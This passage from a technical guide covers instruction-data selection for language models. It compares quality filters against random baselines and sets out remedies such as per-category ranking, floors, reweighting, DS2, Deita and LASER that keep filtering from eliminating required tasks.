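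It is less clear whether the decline in mathematics is real. The decline is 11 problems out of 500, or 2.2 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points if the scores are treated as independent. The gain on HumanEval+ is half its standard error of 5.2 points. The gain of 3.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard is much harder to attribute to chance, because that test has thousands of questions.

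Without BIG-Bench Hard, the mean falls from 69.64 with minimal processing to 68.87 with the strictest checks. But the minimal-processing scores may not come from a matched run, because four of them also appear elsewhere in *ZGCM-1* for a model tuned on a corpus the team describes as carefully curated. The comparison between broad and strict filtering is safer.

The ZGCM team acknowledges that the test scores moved in different directions, but still takes the rise in the average as support for choosing quality over volume. The results suggest that the team could discard much of the pool without lowering the average. They don't show that selecting for quality caused the rise, because the team had no random subset of 1.145 million examples for comparison. None of the six tests covers refusals or multi-turn dialogue, although the tuning data include both.

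A developer can avoid this problem by reporting the change on every test alongside the mean, and by deciding before training how large a drop to accept in each category. The limit has to be larger than the test's error. A one-point limit on HumanEval, for example, would reject many harmless filters by chance.

### What random baselines have shown

Random selection has been hard to beat. Diddee and Ippolito applied four selection methods, including the AlpaGasus grader, to Alpaca, Dolly and two other pools. They tuned LLaMA-7B on subsets of up to 10,000 examples and compared each selection with three random subsets. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random selection in every setting. An IFD method was the best of the four on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a trial at one size may not predict the result at another.

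The choice of test mattered just as much. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive when Diddee and Ippolito averaged seven tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat training on any subset. None of their tests involved writing code, so their results offer no evidence about the AlpaGasus explanation.

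Diddee and Ippolito also trained models on random examples that none of the methods had selected, and these models usually did worse than all the others. The methods had evidently found some useful examples, though often not enough to beat an ordinary random draw. In a few cases, the subsets may have beaten the full pool only because Diddee and Ippolito did not tune the training settings for the larger set.

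Xia and colleagues tested six methods on larger pools, using about a million examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. None of the methods used an external grader, because grading pools of that size would have cost too much. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point on average. Their significance tests also found no advantage, but they seem to have combined scores from benchmarks with very different typical levels, which would make a modest gain hard to detect.

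The scores on individual tests are more informative. These are for models tuned on 10,000 OpenHermes examples.

| Model and test | Five random subsets | Highest IFD | Highest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 81.7 to 83.5 | 79.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, HumanEval | 59.3 to 64.3 | 68.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, MMLU | 67.9 to 68.9 | 56.7 | 68.9 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 53.9 to 59.7 | 53.5 | 50.7 |
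| Llama3-8B, HumanEval | 42.1 to 49.0 | 32.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama3-8B, MMLU | 62.7 to 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

Selecting data by cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, lowered Qwen2's score in school mathematics by more than 26 points but did no visible harm to its code score. Selecting by IFD gave Qwen2 a better code score than any random subset did, but gave Llama3 a worse one than any random subset did. Each model scored the pool separately, so the two selections differed, and testing only Qwen2 would not have revealed the problem with Llama3.

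Xia and colleagues then grouped the examples into clusters and took high-scoring ones from each, which is close to the proportional set in the four-set design. With cross-entropy as the score, Qwen2's mathematics result recovered from 55.0 to 81.1, which suggests that it had been low because of the examples the earlier selection left out. With IFD, the change raised Qwen2's MMLU result from 56.7 to 66.8 but lowered its HumanEval result from 68.5 to 59.7.

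Newer studies are more favourable to selection. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its method beat random selection and seven other methods on three pools, with the same training settings and 10,000 examples each time. Its average score was mostly 1–3% higher than the best competitor's. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on random samples of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the original Alpaca model, which was trained on the full pool.

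The largest recent test of prompted quality scores, *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), used training data for models that handle images. The team assembled 24 million examples and had two Qwen models rate every exchange from 1 to 5 for formatting, relevance, dependence on the image, and how well the image matched the question. They then trained a small model on the data that passed various thresholds, using each rating alone and all four together. Filtering generally did not improve the model's average score on 11 tests compared with training on the full dataset.

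Two patterns in the ratings may explain this result. More than 97% of exchanges scored 4 or 5 for formatting, so the formatting score could separate very few of them. Mathematics scored lower than other categories on all four qualities, so a strict threshold would have removed a disproportionate share of it. Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to these particular scores and note that other selection methods have worked on similar data. They compared the filtered sets with the full dataset, not with random subsets of the same size, so filtering by score may still have kept better examples than random sampling would have.

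## Ways to filter for quality without losing tasks

A developer who finds that a filter has cut a required task can usually fix the selection and still use the quality scores. The easiest fixes reuse existing labels and scores. More demanding ones compute embeddings, grade the data again or generate new examples. The choice depends on why the task lost examples, because some of these methods don't correct for a grader that scores a whole task too low.

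### Ranking within each category

The simplest repair is to rank programs against other programs and essays against other essays:

1. Decide how many examples to take from each category. The pool's own proportions are a sensible default.
2. Sort each category separately by score.
3. Take the top examples in each category until its quota is full.

Here is the effect on the invented pool of 100,000 examples.

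| Category | In the pool | One ranking for everything | Ranking within categories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60,000 | 7,500 | 6,000 | −1,500 |
| Rewriting | 20,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 | +200 |
| Mathematics | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | +500 |
| Code | 8,000 | 190 | 800 | +610 |
| Niche task | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | +190 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The fix removes the 1,500 lowest-scoring chat examples in the subset and needs no new scores. It also cancels any penalty that applies equally to a whole category. If the grader scores every program half a point too low, their ranking doesn't change, and the filter still keeps the same 800.

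A floor is a looser rule because it sets only a minimum for each category. The developer fills every floor with that category's best examples, then fills the remaining places with the best examples left in any category. This gives the highest total score possible while meeting every floor. With a floor of 500 for each category in the invented pool, code gains 310 examples and the niche task gains 490. Mathematics stays at 500, and chat and rewriting lose 800 between them. Floors suit small but required tasks, since keeping the pool's proportions would leave only 200 invoice examples.

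Neither rule helps when the grader is biased within a category. If the grader prefers long programs with many comments, those will still displace short ones. Format can also be a category, so a developer who needs one-word answers can set a separate floor for them.

Labelling errors also do more harm here than in counting. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 2% of the other 92,000 examples, or 1,840, as code. If the original filter keeps these at the same rate as other non-code examples, about 196 of them score above its threshold, compared with 190 real programs. More than half of the highest-scoring examples labelled as code would then not be code.

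The best evidence for category quotas comes from LASER, a selection method by Mirza and colleagues. They scored 707,000 examples for difficulty and quality, and multiplied the two scores. Selecting the 100,000 examples with the highest products from the whole pool worked only marginally better than random selection, and worse than ranking by difficulty or quality alone. Results were much better when they used the same scores but gave each task category a fixed share and spread the selection over clusters within each category. They made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed shares contributed.

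They also built five pools, each dominated by two categories, and drew 25,000 examples from each. LASER was the only method that made the mix more even.

### Repeating the examples that survived

Sometimes only the selected subset remains, because someone deleted the rest or never released it. The developer can then give each category a weight:

weight = target share / current share

A weight of 2 means the model trains on each example twice as often. These weights would restore the original mix of the invented pool.

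| Category | Current share | Target share | Weight | Different examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75% | 60% | 0.8 | 7,500 |
| Rewriting | 18% | 20% | 1.1 | 1,800 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 500 |
| Code | 1.9% | 8% | 4.2 | 190 |
| Niche task | 0.1% | 2% | 20.0 | 10 |

Each of the ten surviving invoice examples would have to appear 20 times to make 200 rows. Ranking within categories also gives 200 rows, but with 200 different invoices. Over three passes, the model would train on each of the ten examples 60 times, and it might memorise them without learning to handle other invoices. If no examples survive, the task's current share is zero and no weight can restore the task.

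In *JT-DA*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about tables. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to grade their training examples from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, and dropped any that scored below 8.5. They then weighted six categories towards equal shares of 16.7% each.

The published mix is far from equal, with basic table operations at 31.16% and advanced data analysis at 0.59%. If these figures describe the data before weighting, each advanced analysis example needed a weight of about 28. If they describe the data after weighting, the weighting fell well short of its target.

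Another of their filters removes answers shorter than five tokens or 25 characters, unless the example includes explicit reasoning. It would remove a correct one-number answer given without reasoning. Weighting the six categories can't restore these short answers, because they are not one of the categories.

Modest weights are less risky. Doubling 500 varied mathematics examples is a reasonable temporary fix, but repeating ten invoice examples 20 times is a sign that the developer needs more of them.

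### Correcting scores and favouring rare examples

Other methods compare examples by their embeddings. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses embeddings to correct random errors in a grader's scores. Its method, DS2, assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours deserve the same score, so if the three scores differ, the grader must have made a mistake.

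With only two possible scores, high and low, the chance that all three examples score high is

h(1 − m)³ + (1 − h)f³

Here h is the share of examples that deserve a high score, m is the chance that the grader marks such an example low, and f is the chance that it marks a low-quality example high. Similar equations cover the other combinations. Pang and colleagues count how often each combination occurs and solve for the unknown error rates, although their scale has six scores instead of two.

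DS2 then estimates how many examples with each score were scored wrongly. Suppose the grader gives 10,000 of 100,000 examples a 5, and DS2 estimates from the equations that 5,000 examples in the pool deserve a 5 and that the grader recognises 80% of them. Then only 4,000 of the 10,000 deserve their score. DS2 assumes the other 6,000 are the ones whose scores agree least with their neighbours' scores, and moves them towards those scores.

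Finally, DS2 sorts the pool by corrected score and breaks ties in favour of rare examples, meaning those least similar to their neighbours. Because so many scores are tied, the tie-break can determine much of the selection.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on 300,000 examples from five datasets. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 10,000 examples in each selection.

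| Training set | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 63.5 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 57.7 |
| Random | 63.4 | 39.1 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 57.4 |
| Highest scores (AlpaGasus method) | 63.4 | 42.6 | 66.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
| DS2 without score correction | 63.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.2 |
| DS2 | 64.0 | 50.3 | 67.5 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 61.4 |

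Favouring rare examples raised the mean by 2.1 points over the AlpaGasus method, mostly through TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Correcting the scores added another 1.2 points. Most of that came from GSM8K, where the researchers used only 200 questions, so the 5.5-point gain there is 11 questions and could be chance. With Llama 2 7B as the base model and the same grader, training on the DS2 selection gave an average of 36.6, compared with 38.0 for the full pool. None of the five tests involves writing code.

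DS2 is poorly suited to correcting a grader that scores one kind of task too low. A program's nearest neighbours are usually other programs, so if the grader marks them all too low, their scores agree and DS2 finds nothing to correct. DS2 also assumes that the grader makes the same pattern of errors on every kind of example, which is false when a grader can judge essays but not proofs.

The assumption about neighbours is also unreliable for tasks with exact answers, since a working program and a broken one may differ by a single character. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with similar texts. They also found that correction pulled rare high scores towards the most common score, 3, so they added a setting to limit the effect.

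Favouring rare examples didn't keep the sources in balance either. WizardLM, one of five datasets, supplied a third of the pool but 60–70% of the selected examples.

### Selecting for quality and variety together

Deita, which did well against random selection in Diddee and Ippolito's tests, builds variety into the selection itself. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, start by training two small scorers:

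1. Take 2,000 Alpaca examples and have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions together and ask it to rank and score them. Seeing them side by side leads it to give more varied scores than it gives to single examples.
3. Train a 7B model to predict the complexity scores.
4. Do the same for quality by having ChatGPT improve each response five times.

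The developer then runs the scorers on the whole pool and sorts it by the combined scores. Working down the list, the developer adds an example only if its embedding is far enough from those of the examples already chosen, and stops when the subset is full.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on a strong pool of 300,000 examples and a weaker one of 100,000. For each test, they selected 6,000 examples, trained a model on them, and used GPT-4 to score the model on MT-Bench.

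| Quality measure | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT rating each example directly | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained scorer, same 50,000 candidates | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained scorer, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Rating examples one at a time, as in AlpaGasus, did worse than choosing them at random. In a separate comparison, the distance rule raised the score from 5.82 to 6.17 on the strong pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 on the weak one. But ChatGPT was prompted to improve responses by adding depth and detail, so the quality scorer learns to give higher scores for both, and the GPT-4 judge may do the same.

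The distance rule blocks near-copies but doesn't guarantee any task a place in the selected data. Six thousand essays on different subjects would satisfy it. It can even exclude most examples of a task whose requests all look alike, such as turning invoices into JSON, because they are too close to one already chosen.

When Mirza and colleagues applied Deita to their pool of eight datasets, two of the datasets dominated the selection. On the lopsided pools, Deita often made the imbalance worse, and it ran short of examples different enough to add.

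#### Leverage scores

Leverage scores measure how unusual an example is within the whole pool, and need no distance threshold. Write each example's embedding as a column of numbers x, and stack all the embeddings as the rows of a table X. In the standard definition, the leverage of an example is

ℓ(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

Suppose 99 examples have the embedding (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Each common example has leverage 1/99 and the rare one has leverage 1, so sampling in proportion to leverage makes the rare example 99 times as likely to be drawn first as any one of the common examples.

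Leverage doesn't measure correctness, and garbled text can have high leverage because it is unusual. A developer should therefore remove clearly bad examples before sampling by leverage. Ma and colleagues used leverage sampling on web text, but nobody appears to have tested whether it can repair a grader's selection of instruction data.

#### A total with diminishing returns

Adding up individual scores gives the thousandth essay as much credit as the first. A developer can change that by taking a square root within each category:

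total = Σ √(sum of the scores of the chosen examples in category c), summed over all categories

The developer builds the subset by repeatedly adding whichever example raises the total most. If every example scores 1, the 1,000th chat example adds 0.016 to the total and the 11th invoice example adds 0.154, so the developer adds the invoice example first. Unlike a fixed quota, this rule lets a category with much better examples take more places.

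If the scores were equal, the rule would give every category the same number of examples, which may be far too many for a minor task. A gentler curve or category weights would reduce that effect. Clusters can replace the categories, but the rule then preserves only the differences that the clusters capture.

### Selecting towards sample questions

A developer who knows which tasks the model must do can select examples for them directly. Ivison and colleagues did this with RDS+, their method for choosing the examples most similar to a set of sample prompts. To cover several tasks, they cycled through them, each time adding the unused example closest to that task's samples, until the subset was full.

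Selecting from each task in turn, often called round-robin selection, stops a common task from filling the subset, but it also gives every listed task an equal number of turns. In the invented pool, five tasks would get 2,000 places each, and for the niche task, the subset would include every invoice example in the pool, good or bad. Giving some tasks fewer turns avoids this.

The method protects only the tasks on the list. When Ivison and colleagues used only chat requests as samples, scores on passage questions fell. Safety refusals, short answers and less common languages need their own samples. These samples must not come from the final test, or the test will no longer measure how the model handles new questions.

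Similarity also does not guarantee quality, since a wrong answer to a relevant question can be very close to the samples. One compromise is to collect several times as many nearby examples as the task needs, score them with a grader that can judge the task, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

### Grading each category by its own standard

Ranking within a category works only if the scores put that category's examples in a sensible order. If they don't, the developer needs a different grader for that category. Mirza and colleagues use four scoring methods for their seven categories.

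For mathematics, a model trained to check reasoning scores each step of a solution, treating each line break as the start of a new step. The solution's overall score is its lowest step score, because one false step can ruin a proof even if the rest is good.

For code, a 14B coding model judges whether the program works and writes a corrected version. The score is the fraction of lines left unchanged, halved if the model judges the program faulty. If the model changes two lines of a ten-line program, the score is 0.8 if it judged the program correct and 0.4 if it didn't. A correct answer that contains no code gets 0.5, so a good explanation of a programming idea ranks below most working programs.

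**Writing and brainstorming.** A language model lists the constraints in the request, such as a word limit or a banned word. Software checks the simple ones and a language model checks the rest. If the response meets n of k constraints, it scores

n × (n / k)

A response that meets three out of four constraints scores 2.25, while one that meets two out of two scores 2. The formula can therefore rank a response with a mistake above a perfect one, because it gives higher scores to requests with many constraints.

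**Reasoning, factual questions and extraction.** These three categories use Deita's general quality scorer. *Safactory* found that this scorer gives higher scores to long, well-formatted responses, so it is a doubtful choice for extraction, where the right answer may be one word. The category quota keeps extraction examples in the dataset, but the filter can still drop those with the shortest answers.

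LASER scores each example by multiplying its quality by its difficulty, which is a prediction of how likely an average model is to get the example wrong. Within each category, it makes one cluster for each place to fill and takes the highest-scoring example from each cluster, skipping clusters whose best example falls outside the category's top fifth. It then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring examples left.

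#### What the separate graders achieved

Mirza and colleagues tested the code reviewer on 1,000 programs with known results. It judged 70% of them correctly, and its scores correlated with correctness at only 0.41. A general model of the same size did equally well.

They also compared the scorers by tuning Mistral-7B on 25,000 examples at a time. Step checking clearly helped in mathematics, and constraint checking beat both random selection and Deita's scorer on writing. The code scorer beat Deita's on HumanEval but did about as well as random selection on the programming tests, so a specialised scorer is not necessarily a good one. The general scorer noticeably helped only on TruthfulQA.

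The full method did better than its parts. Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples and tuned five base models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. On average over 17 evaluations, LASER beat random selection, choosing the longest responses, and Deita. It also beat training on all 707,000 examples for every model except the smallest. With Mistral-7B, 50,000 examples were enough to beat training on the full pool, but at 1,000 examples LASER was not the best method. They chart these results as normalised gains, which makes the size of the advantage hard to compare with other studies.

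The evaluations have a gap in extraction, where this kind of filter is most likely to do damage. The only test assigned to extraction is OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It doesn't require a model to find an answer in a passage, so it could miss a loss like the one Ivison and colleagues found on SQuAD.

Separate graders can be simpler than this. If counting has flagged only code, a developer can keep the other scores and run tests on the 8,000 programs in the invented pool. For extraction, a rubric can give credit for being correct, complete and in the requested format, and none for explanation. Scores from different graders are not comparable, so the developer still has to rank examples within each category.

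### Rewriting weak examples and making new ones

If a category contains too few good examples, selection alone will not be enough, but the developer can repair the weak ones. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* does this with examples that would otherwise be discarded. LASER's code reviewer already writes a corrected version of each faulty program, though the method uses it only to calculate a score. A developer could run the corrected program and keep it if it passes.

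Chi and colleagues add reasoning to examples that have only a final answer. For some table questions, a language model writes a program to compute the answer, and the program runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment). The training example then includes the program as well as the question.

They also create new examples for tasks that public datasets neglect:

- For ten tasks with regular question formats, rules generate both the question and the answer from a table.
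- For four less regular tasks, a language model writes the examples and two other models grade them. An example survives only if both give it perfect marks.
- For multi-step analysis, a strong model answers each question five times. A vote chooses the reference answer, with human checks where necessary.

Rules would work well for the invoice task, because a program can generate each invoice from a JSON record, so the correct answer is known in advance. The developer should use many layouts, because a model learns little more from 1,000 invoices with the same template than from a few.

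Rewriting can also remove the task it is meant to preserve. If a developer asks a model to improve a one-word answer by adding depth and detail, as in Deita's prompt, the new answer will probably score higher but will no longer show how to answer briefly. The prompt should instead ask the model to correct errors and keep the requested format. Checking the rewritten answers with only the original grader would bring back its bias.

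Rewriting examples is usually the most expensive remedy, but the developer doesn't have to rewrite the whole pool. In the invented case, code is 610 examples short of its original share. If half of the rewritten programs pass their tests, the developer needs about 1,220 rewrites.

### When a floor would keep bad data

The main objection to floors is that they force a developer to keep examples that a good filter would remove. If only 60 of the 2,000 invoice examples are correct, a floor of 200 keeps at least 140 wrong ones. Repeating the kept examples would train the model on the same mistakes.

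LASER has this weakness despite its cutoff. The top fifth of each category passes, even if every example in the category is wrong. LASER then fills any empty places with the highest-scoring remaining examples.

A safer rule checks correctness before it applies the floor:

1. Remove examples that fail a test suited to the task, such as running the program or comparing every field of the JSON record.
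2. Rank the examples that pass and fill the floor from them.
3. If there aren't enough, repair or generate more and put them through the same test.
4. If there still aren't enough, leave the floor unfilled and record the shortage.

The check has to be accurate, especially when most of the examples are bad. Suppose 20% of the programs work, and a reviewer is right 70% of the time about both working and broken ones. Out of 1,000 programs, the reviewer passes 140 that work and 240 that don't, so only 37% of the programs that pass actually work. Running the programs against good tests would be much more accurate.

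Advice and creative writing have no such test, so the best available safeguards are to set a low minimum score within each category and have a person read a sample.

### Which remedy suits which cause

| Why the task shrank | What to try first | What won't fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric rewards detail that the task doesn't need | Rank within categories; if short answers still lose, use a rubric for that task | Correcting scores from neighbours, which have the same bias |
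| The grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones | Run tests, check steps or compare with verified answers | Ranking within categories by the same scores |
| Most scores are tied | Rank within categories and break ties at random or by rarity | Moving the threshold by one step |
| A strict threshold magnifies a small bias | Rank within categories | Testing the filter only at a looser threshold |
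| The category is too small for any fair cut | Set a floor, keep a larger subset or generate examples | Keeping the pool's proportions |
| The examples really are worse | Verify, rewrite or replace them | A floor or extra weight on its own |
| One format shrinks inside every category | Label the format and give it its own floor | Floors or clusters based only on topic |
| Only the selected subset is left | Use modest weights and find new data | Heavy repetition of a few survivors |
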